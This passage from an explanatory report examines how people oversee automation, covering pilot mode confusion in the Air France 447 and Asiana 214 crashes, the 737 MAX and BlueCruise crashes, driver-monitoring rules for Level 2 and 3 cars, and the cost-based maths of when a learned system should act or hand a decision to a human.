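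Because the program tries every sequence, it can find cases that test pilots would be unlikely to encounter. It can also report physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude twice without leaving it, which the analyst then has to exclude by adding detail. Analysts have to assume a pilot's mental model because they can't observe it directly. A disagreement between that model and the automation therefore shows that a pilot who thinks this way could be confused, but not how many pilots do think this way or how often the sequence occurs. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined the method with simulations of how pilots and automation behave over time.

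### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the next four and a half minutes from the flight recorders.

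| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust, and the flight controls change from "normal law" to "alternate law" | The co-pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The airspeed displays are wrong | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of the speeds, then alternate law |
| 2:10:26 | The flight director returns in a new mode | Neither co-pilot mentions the change |
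| 2:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed display is right again after 29 seconds | The aircraft is still climbing |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | The co-pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:42 | The warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | |

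The co-pilot took over almost instantly. Forty-six seconds later the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. According to BEA's simulation, if the co-pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

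Two mode changes happened in that time. One was a change from normal to alternate control law. A control law is the set of rules by which the flight computers turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft out of a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. In alternate law, the same pull can stall the aircraft. The nose responds to the stick almost exactly as it does in normal law, so the co-pilot could not easily feel the difference. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull harder as the speed drops towards a stall, but an A330 in alternate law lacks this cue too.

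The other change was in the flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot how to steer to reach a target. Before the failure, the target was the cruising altitude. The bars vanished when the speed readings disagreed and came back by themselves when two readings matched, whereas the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. The bars returned in vertical speed mode, at first with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the aircraft's rate of climb at the time, and later with a target of 1,400. A pilot who thought the bars were still guiding the aircraft to its cruising altitude would have followed them upwards.

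A third feature made recovery harder. When the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots, the computers treat readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid, and the stall warning stops. The warning was therefore silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, the co-pilot reacted by raising the nose, which silenced it.

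The recorders preserved the stick movements, the voices and some of the displays, but not the positions of the flight director bars, which BEA recalculated with varying precision. BEA also had to infer what the co-pilots believed. It considered it possible that the co-pilot flying was not fully aware of the change of law and trusted a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. It thought that the co-pilot had probably tried to follow the bars, and might have taken them as a means of keeping to the cruising level. Other clues suggest that the co-pilot wrongly feared flying too fast, having reduced thrust shortly before the warning and later spoken of an impression of speed. These explanations can all be true at once. Mode confusion is therefore a well-supported interpretation of the crash, but the investigators did not observe it directly.

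Later accounts simplified the report. Flying's magazine article *The Final Chapter* attributed almost all of the events that led to the crash to the crew's training and expectations. The BEA did give training a prominent place in its list, noting that neither co-pilot had practised manual flying at high altitude. But it also listed the lack of a clear display showing that the airspeeds disagreed, a stall warning with no visual confirmation, misleading flight director bars, and the failure of the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities to learn from earlier flights.

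### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope had been out of service since June, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, and the crew were flying the approach by eye.

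The aircraft lined up with the runway 14 nautical miles out, slightly too high. Air traffic control asked the crew to keep to 180 knots until they were five miles away, and by then they were much too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. In this mode the autopilot flies to the altitude set on its panel, which was higher than the aircraft's, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

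At 500 feet above the airport, the airspeed was 137 knots, which was right for landing, but it was still falling. The thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the correct slope. At that rate, it would reach the ground in 25 seconds. Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, called the normal-looking cues at this stage deceptive. The crew realised that they were low and slow at about 200 feet, and tried to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. One of them called for it 1.5 seconds before the impact, which came at 106 knots.

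The invented autothrottle resembles the 777's, which can add power by itself when the speed gets too low, but not when it is in HOLD mode. A pilot who had learned that the autothrottle keeps the speed from getting too low would be right for nearly an entire career.

The evidence about what the crew believed is better here than for Air France 447 because the pilots survived. The supervising pilot told investigators he had assumed the autothrottle was maintaining the speed. The investigators concluded that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle worked together. The NTSB's probable cause included the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", along with the mismanaged descent, poor airspeed monitoring and the late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automatic systems and the inadequate descriptions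 of them in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training, which the NTSB said had made mode error more likely.

Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, on the pilots' website Code7700, begins with the crew starting the approach too high and then making mistakes with the automation that took them higher still. Both accounts fit the NTSB's findings, but overreliance alone does not explain why the speed fell, because the crew would have relied on the autothrottle just as much if it had stayed in a mode that controlled speed. The NTSB (2014) also looked beyond the crew, addressing 15 of its 27 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, four to Asiana and two to Boeing.

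### When the machine takes control from the pilot

In both accidents the pilots had control but did not understand what the automation was still doing for them. Automation can also take control from a pilot, and whether this is safe depends on how good its evidence is and how readily it gives control back.

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the ground. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment so that it rarely interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn and could not have responded to a request to take over.

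Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the air, and the system relied on one sensor at a time. When a sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the system pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots kept bringing it back up. They could interrupt the system with switches on the control column, but it could start again a few seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft crashed, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to think it existed. They could have stopped it permanently by cutting off the electric motor that moved the tail, but they first had to work out what was wrong while the nose kept dropping.

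Both systems act without consent, as emergency braking does in a car. The fighter's system acts once, when a threat is nearly certain, and then stops. The 737 MAX system repeated its action on the same false reading, no matter how often the pilots opposed it.

### Confusion that did no harm

Accident reports on mode confusion omit the crews who made the same mistake but noticed it in time, so they don't show how dangerous the mistake usually is.

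BEA compared Air France 447 with 13 earlier flights on which A330s or the closely related A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every crew later re-engaged it. The stall warning sounded on nine. The recordings gave no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which includes switching off the flight director. Yet the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, except where crews descended on purpose, and nobody was hurt. Skipping the procedure therefore can't by itself explain the crash. Air France 447 differed from these flights by climbing steeply in the first minute after the autopilot disconnected. BEA studied only the cases for which it had enough data and left out several others it knew of, so the comparison doesn't show that one in fourteen such flights crashes.

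Surveys cover more ordinary flying than accident reports do. The 135 pilots who answered Sarter and Woods's questionnaire had flown the 737-300 for an average of 944 hours, or about 127,000 hours in total. They gave 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes, about one per 4,500 hours. The true rate is probably higher, since pilots forget minor surprises and cannot report changes they never noticed. However, only 15% of the pilots surveyed replied, and those who had experienced such a change may have been more likely to do so.

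One pilot described an event that resembled the two accidents. Air traffic control had stopped the aircraft at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not updated the altitude in the flight computer. When the descent was due, the automation kept the aircraft level and the airspeed dropped from 280 to 190 knots. The pilots worked out what had happened and started the descent. The computer then put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to catch up, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The flight continued, and researchers might never have learned of the event without the survey.

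The figure from the simulator is much higher. In the NASA study that produced the MD-88 example, 22 crews each flew a two-hour mission, and the researchers described five departures from the assigned altitude, or about one for every nine hours of flying. Some of the five may not have come from mode confusion, and a mission written for research may contain more complications than an ordinary flight. But the researchers were watching, so the count did not depend on pilots noticing and remembering their errors.

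Confidential reporting schemes collect accounts from thousands of real flights. Sarter and Woods pointed out that reports to the main American scheme covered only incidents serious enough to threaten safety, so the reports leave out the harmless mode errors needed to calculate how often mode errors occur. A US airline association, quoted by Flight Safety Foundation (2008), nonetheless called mode errors "commonly occurring" and urged carriers or their pilots to act soon against them.

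Some airlines put observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record the errors that crews catch as well as those they miss. These audits come closest to giving a true error rate, but they probably share a weakness that BEA described in cockpit inspections. Crews know what the inspector expects and generally manage to avoid showing their departures from procedure. Inspections were also rare, with about 80 a year for Air France's 350,000 flights.

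## Partly automated cars on public roads

Drivers of partly automated cars can know that the system is on and still fail to watch the road, whereas the crew of Asiana 214 could see the runway but were wrong about what the automation was doing. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two such crashes, which killed three people in early 2024. Both cars had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, so the evidence about the drivers' attention is unusually detailed.

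### Two crashes into stationary cars

The cars were Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with steering that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. On motorways that Ford has mapped, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

On the evening of 24 February, one of the Fords was travelling at 75 mph in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver had changed lanes quickly to avoid it about 5 to 15 seconds earlier. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

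The second crash happened at 3:16 in the morning on 3 March in Philadelphia. The Ford was doing 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them, but the Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The curve of the road allowed a clear view for about five seconds at the Ford's speed, or about eight at the speed limit, though the swerving car may have blocked part of it.

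### Why the car did not request a takeover

The Philadelphia car recorded what its radar and forward camera together reported in the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | What the sensors reported | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle off to the right, probably the one that had swerved | Nothing |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle ahead | Nothing |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with confidence 0 on a scale of 0 to 5 | Nothing |
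| 0.2 s to impact | The same vehicle | Requested a collision warning, but no braking |

Two systems could have slowed the car. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore stationary vehicles, defined as those its sensors have never detected moving, because radar can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking hard for an overpass could cause a rear-end crash. Automatic emergency braking has no speed cut-off of this kind, but it acts only at the highest confidence level, and the forward camera detected no threat. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded the sensor data saved nothing. Other recorders showed that emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

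Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car at high speed at night. Drivers had little chance of knowing this. The owner's manual gave the car's top speed as the limit for detecting vehicles ahead and warned about unlit vehicles at night, but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

A car can request a takeover only when something triggers the request. BlueCruise can tell the driver to resume control, and it needs visible lane markings to keep running, but neither car's data showed a problem until 0.4 seconds before the Philadelphia crash. The average takeover time in the pooled driving studies is several times that. Level 2 systems are designed to allow for a missing request, because the driver is responsible for noticing what the car misses.

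One part of the failure was predictable, however, because the 65 mph cut-off is a fixed rule that Ford's engineers wrote. It is hard to foresee when the sensors will be uncertain about a particular object. When a car passes 65 mph, it could display a warning that it will no longer slow for stopped vehicles, but drivers might soon learn to ignore a message they saw on nearly every motorway trip.

### Where the drivers looked

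The camera on the steering column classifies the driver's gaze by zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. If the driver looks away for five seconds without a break, the system gives an alert. If the driver still does not look up, it adds more insistent sounds and vibration, and finally brakes. A 0.2-second glance at the road usually restarts the five-second count.

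The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds the driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look turned back to the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. No look away from the road lasted close to five seconds, so the system gave no alert and rated the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

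It had given two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The second did not escalate, so the driver probably looked up, when the Honda was between 550 and 880 feet ahead, and then went back to the screen. A stopped car seen from behind looks much like a moving one until its image starts to grow, and a fraction of a second is too short to notice the growth. People are also more likely to miss a hazard they don't expect, which is the effect of rare targets again. The NTSB cites experiments in which people could spot a road hazard in clips of under half a second when half of the clips contained one, but missed 57% of the hazards when only one clip in a hundred did.

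Part of the problem is a poorly chosen timer, which Ford could change. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates car safety, gives its top marks only to cars that warn drivers after they look away for three seconds. The cars must also warn when shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within thirty, and only a two-second look at the road restarts that count. Under these rules, the San Antonio driver's second alert would have come at least two seconds sooner, and the 0.4-second glances would not have restarted the count. It is less clear whether this would have prevented the crash, because the driver received two alerts and returned to the screen after each.

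Throughout the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen and rated the driver attentive with high confidence. Its one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver facing forward with open eyes, holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car. Whenever that person looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system recorded the gaze as on the windscreen. The camera sits below the phone and points up at the face, so it can't see what lies between the eyes and the road, and a better timer would not fix that.

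A camera that tracks gaze can detect that a driver's eyes are shut or on a screen, but it can't confirm that a driver whose eyes are on the road is paying attention. The cameras in these cars were not designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication, and the NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. A sober driver who is looking at the road may still be thinking about something else. The NTSB also cites a 2018 study showing that drivers can notice a hazard and still wait for the car to deal with it.

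Another approach is to have the driver share the steering. The NTSB describes research suggesting that drivers monitor the system more closely when it keeps the lane a little loosely and lets them steer along with it. This only works if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, which BlueCruise does not require.

### Probable causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was distraction, probably by the navigation screen, due to overreliance on the automation. The system's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position also contributed. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit and may have stopped there because of intoxication. The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was alcohol impairment, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The distraction again stemmed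 from overreliance. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run far above the speed limit in a work zone.

Overreliance is the least certain part of these findings, because investigators interviewed neither driver. They inferred it from the drivers' glances, the alerts and, in San Antonio, the driver's 11,000 miles of experience with the car. People also look at navigation screens when driving by hand, and drunk drivers hit stopped cars without automation. Still, the NTSB's wider evidence makes the inference reasonable. Several studies of real driving found that drivers do more things unrelated to driving in Level 2 mode than when driving manually. In a survey of owners of three makers' systems, 12% to 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating them as fully self-driving.

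For new vehicles, the NTSB asked Ford to make the driver-monitoring cameras add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn sooner. It also asked Ford to let BlueCruise run only with emergency braking switched on, and to make its automatic speed control allow less speeding. Drivers could set the speed control to as much as 20 mph over the limit, or leave it off. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator to require better driver monitoring, recording of Level 2 data and automatic crash notification in all new Level 2 cars. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems.

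In a statement that the news site ArcaMax published, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". It called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The first claim is compatible with the findings, because the systems largely worked as Ford had designed them and the NTSB criticized the design. The remark about alcohol needs qualifying, because only one of the two Ford drivers was drunk. Ford acknowledged this, according to the Reuters reporter Shepardson. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary car had been drinking, and police found no sign of intoxication in the Ford driver, who was responsible for avoiding the stationary car.

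Better hardware may improve safety more than better monitoring. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to start braking for them at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. That would cut the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%. According to the trade publication CBT News, the board also concluded that a later version of the BlueCruise software would not have prevented the crashes.

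### Rules for cars that let the driver look away

At Level 3 the driver may watch a film, so it makes no sense to punish drivers for looking away. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, is the main international rule for such cars. It originally covered automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car has to keep driving while it waits, and must strengthen the warning, with vibration or something similar, within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, braking gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe fault, the car may begin the manoeuvre sooner. A driver who takes hold of the wheel during the request gets control back only once the car confirms that they are looking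 at the road or the mirrors. Researchers who time takeovers leave out the first touch of the wheel for a similar reason.

For an event known in advance, such as the end of the approved stretch, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 163 metres. The car therefore needs about 520 metres of warning, which is further than its sensors usually reach, so the warning has to come from a map. For an obstacle that appears at shorter range, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer itself. In the San Antonio crash, a Level 3 car would have had to detect the Honda unaided.

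The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It looks for at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a takeover request. It also issues a takeover request if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat. These signs can show that a person is awake, but someone absorbed in a film also blinks and shifts in the seat. A driver who counts as available may therefore have little awareness of the traffic situation, and would have to regain it in the ten seconds allowed for the takeover.

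Stopping in lane protects against a driver who never responds, but it leaves a stationary car on a motorway, possibly at night, the kind of obstacle the two Fords failed to detect. Later versions of the regulation let the car change lanes during the manoeuvre, which helps where there is a hard shoulder to reach.

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers supervised systems like BlueCruise and requires the car to check that the driver is still engaged in driving, with eyes on the road. If the driver looks away, the car must warn them within five seconds, the same limit Ford used, then escalate the warnings and finally stop if the driver does not react. The regulation also forbids manufacturers from misleading customers about what such a system can do.

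China issued a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for Level 3 and 4 passenger and goods vehicles on 4 August 2026, and plans to enforce it from July 2027. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Beijing newspaper's report on the standard, describes a requirement that Level 3 cars monitor the driver's ability to take over, and rules for when a car must fall back on a minimal risk strategy. Taken literally, monitoring that ability requires more than detecting that the driver is awake and in the seat. No camera can yet tell whether a driver who has been reading has understood the traffic, so much will depend on which signs of readiness testers accept.

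| Rule | Level | What the car checks in the driver | If the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | 2 | Engagement in the driving, including where the eyes are | Stronger warnings, then a stop |
| UN Regulation 157 | 3 | Presence in the seat, belt fastened, signs of being awake | A stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request |
| GB 44721-2026 | 3 and 4 | At Level 3, ability to take over | A minimal risk strategy |

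The Chinese standard also requires the car, when driving itself, to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. Manufacturers must tell buyers the system's level, its limits and when the user's role changes, and independent laboratories will test the cars on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

### Carmakers that left Level 3

Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. Both systems worked only on motorways, and at first only up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited them to traffic jams. By late 2026 both companies had withdrawn their systems. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Peugeot cars, had shelved its system before selling it. Ford and General Motors plan to launch cars by 2028 that let the driver look away.

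The reasons that emerged were cost, narrow operating conditions, liability and doubts about whether drivers could take over safely. A car that must keep driving for ten seconds after a fault needs extra sensors and backup steering, brakes and power, which add cost whether the system works at 60 km/h or at 130. A buyer who can use it only in traffic jams gets little for the money. The manufacturer is also much more exposed to liability for a crash when the car is doing the driving than at Level 2, where it can blame the person who should have been watching.

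Critics have long argued for skipping Level 3 and going straight to cars that never need their occupants to take over. In 2017, Waymo's chief executive explained that the company, Google's self-driving car business, had dropped a motorway assistance feature after cameras filmed employees in test cars dozing, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company decided that people who had stopped watching the road could not take over well. Level 3 also increases the risk of mode confusion, because the driver's duties change whenever the car drops back to Level 2.

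The opposing argument is that people already stop watching the road in cars they are supposed to supervise. The employees in Google's cars were supposed to be watching the road, so the videos are evidence against supervised automation at least as much as against Level 3. The San Antonio driver looked away in a car whose cruise control would not slow for stopped vehicles, whereas a Level 3 car would have had to detect them itself and give notice before asking for help. On this view, the riskiest design steers well enough that people stop watching but relies on them to detect rare hazards. Level 2 systems are getting better at steering, and the NTSB cites research in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a later version than with an earlier one from the same maker.

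The case for Level 3 depends on the car being able to handle sudden hazards alone, because they don't leave time to give the driver ten seconds of warning. If the car can do this, a late or clumsy human response rarely matters. But a car that good is already close to Level 4 within its conditions, which is one reason companies find Level 3 hard to justify. China may provide a test, since regulators there gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025, and an industry researcher whom 蔺 quoted expected them to reach large numbers by 2027.

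### Driverless taxis that ask for help

Driverless taxis still rely on people. Waymo's 2024 account of its remote assistance describes a car that encounters something ambiguous, such as cones that might or might not close a lane, and sends a question to a member of staff. That person sees the car's camera views and a model of its surroundings, then answers or suggests a path. The car keeps driving and may reject the suggestion. The staff member's role is closer to approving than to taking over, because nobody steers the car remotely and the car's software determines when to ask.

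Remote assistance avoids the worst problem of Level 3, because a stationary car can usually wait for an answer. Some other problems remain. A remote worker starts with no knowledge of the scene and sees it only through cameras. In January 2024, one of Waymo's cars in San Francisco correctly asked for help, but a remote worker wrongly told it to go and it drove through a red light. A moped rider who braked for it fell.

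Requests can also arrive all at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote assistants for confirmation, and so many asked at once that the answers came late and cars waited in junctions, blocking traffic. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is more than forty cars per assistant, which works as long as cars get stuck for unrelated reasons.

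### Crash counts without distances

The two BlueCruise investigations, like the reports on air crashes, leave out the cases that ended harmlessly. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has some evidence of those. When it expanded its own BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, it described reports from owners who took over in time, braking hard to avoid a crash after their cars failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations open in March 2026, according to CBT News.

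Carmakers must tell NHTSA about a serious crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of it. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had each reported fewer than ten. Most of the gap probably exists because some manufacturers learn about more of their cars' crashes than others, and those that learn about fewer look safer in this database. Tesla's cars send it crash data automatically, and most of its reports came from that data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it to ask about the crash.

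The distance people drive with these systems on is also missing. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report it. NHTSA never did so, and in 2026 the NTSB closed the request and classed NHTSA's handling of it as unacceptable. The recommendation that replaced it lists alerts, faults and system status, but not miles.

Ford has published its own mileage total, and *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that drivers passed that mark in autumn 2026. The total doesn't show whether BlueCruise is safer than manual driving. Suppose that manual driving on the same motorways leads to one fatal crash per 200 million miles, an invented figure. A billion miles would then produce five fatal crashes. Ford had reported three with its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025, but two more that it never heard of would erase the apparent improvement. The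 crash reports also cover hands-on use, which the billion miles exclude, and end several months before the mileage count does. Drivers also choose where to switch BlueCruise on, so a fair comparison would need manual miles from equally easy roads and hours.

Comparing cars with and without Level 2 systems avoids the need for the missing distances. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, the Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The study doesn't show what happened while the systems were on, and its cars date from 2013 to 2019. Even so, it provides stronger evidence than the crash reports do that supervised automation is mainly a convenience.

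Level 3 systems have even less of a safety record. With the same invented figure, a system would need to drive about 600 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse than manual driving. Few people bought Level 3 cars, and the cars could drive themselves only in slow motorway traffic, so they will not have covered anywhere near that distance. The withdrawals show that the systems cost more than buyers would pay or companies would risk, and would probably have happened even if every takeover had gone well.

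## Mathematical limits on a learned system's knowledge of its own errors

The Ford's emergency braking did not activate in the Philadelphia crash because the sensors' confidence was below the cutoff for braking. Any machine that can either act or hand over to a human needs such a cutoff. If the machine's confidence is accurate, the right cutoff is easy to calculate. But no method can guarantee accurate confidence without assumptions about the situations the machine will meet, and those assumptions tend to fail in the unusual situations where a human is most needed.

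### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, treat the decision to escalate as a comparison of two costs. Asking a human costs c_l, which stands for the person's time and effort. Acting costs nothing if the machine is right and c_w if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the machine is right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, so asking is cheaper when

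c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Rearranging this gives p < 1 − c_l/c_w. The machine should therefore escalate whenever its probability of being right is below the threshold

τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w

Suppose an error is four times as bad as asking, so c_w = 4c_l and the threshold is 75%. If asking has a loss of 1 and the machine has a 68% chance of being right, acting has an average loss of 0.32 × 4 = 1.28, so the machine should ask. An overconfident machine that puts its chance at 78% will act instead.

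| True chance of being right | Machine's estimate | What the machine does | Expected cost | Cost of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | Asks | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 68% | 78% | Acts | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| 82% | 72% | Asks | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 100% | Acts | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The estimate is off by ten points in every row, but it leads to the wrong decision only when the true probability is 68% or 82%, where the two lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The avoidable cost is the distance from the true probability to the threshold multiplied by c_w, which is 0.07 × 4 = 0.28 in both cases. A machine that adds ten points to all its estimates is in effect using a threshold of 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias, in either direction.

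Small errors in confidence matter more when mistakes are more serious. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold for acting without asking is 99.9%, and the machine has to distinguish a 99.9% chance of being right from a 99.8% chance. In 10,000 test cases, that is the difference between 10 errors and 20.

### Calibration on average and in each case

A system is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. To measure miscalibration, researchers usually sort a system's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the differences.

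Overall averages can hide large errors that cancel out. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, the decisions of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, implied an average accuracy of 80%, close to the true 78%. But the implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, depending on the kind of case.

Even a system that is calibrated at every confidence level can fail to identify the cases it should hand over. For example, a car's vision system might report 80% confidence in a set of cases and be right in 80% of them. Half of these cases are in clear weather, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are in fog, where it is right 65% of the time. If a wrong action has a loss of 4 and asking the driver has a loss of 1, the system should act when its confidence is above 75%. It therefore acts in every case, with an average loss of 0.80. If it acted in clear weather and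 asked in fog, the average loss would be 0.60.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, call this hidden spread grouping loss. They proved that if a developer has only the system's confidence to go on, the best option is to correct its calibration and then apply the threshold. Those steps can't remove any remaining harm that the spread does to decisions. The spread does no harm if the hidden cases all lie on the same side of the threshold, so a mixture of 85% and 77% would be harmless here. They also derived upper and lower bounds on the harm, which help a developer decide whether recalibration is enough or the model needs more training.

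A developer might instead train a separate model to predict the original model's errors. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, proved that such an error predictor can improve on the original model's own estimate only if the original is miscalibrated on some group of cases that the error predictor can pick out. If both models use the same information, any fault the error predictor finds is one the developer could have corrected in the original. But an error predictor may also have extra information. For example, a hospital that buys a model trained on X-rays from elsewhere also has its patients' histories and its doctors' observations, which may reveal errors that nobody could predict from the X-ray.

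### Answering less to err less

In selective prediction, a system withholds its answer when its confidence is below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases for people. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that withholds its wrong answers first. If the ideal system would be right in 80% of cases when answering all of them, it can answer 80% of them without error. If it has to answer 90%, about 89% of its answers are right. Real systems do worse because they give high confidence to some wrong answers and low confidence to some right ones.

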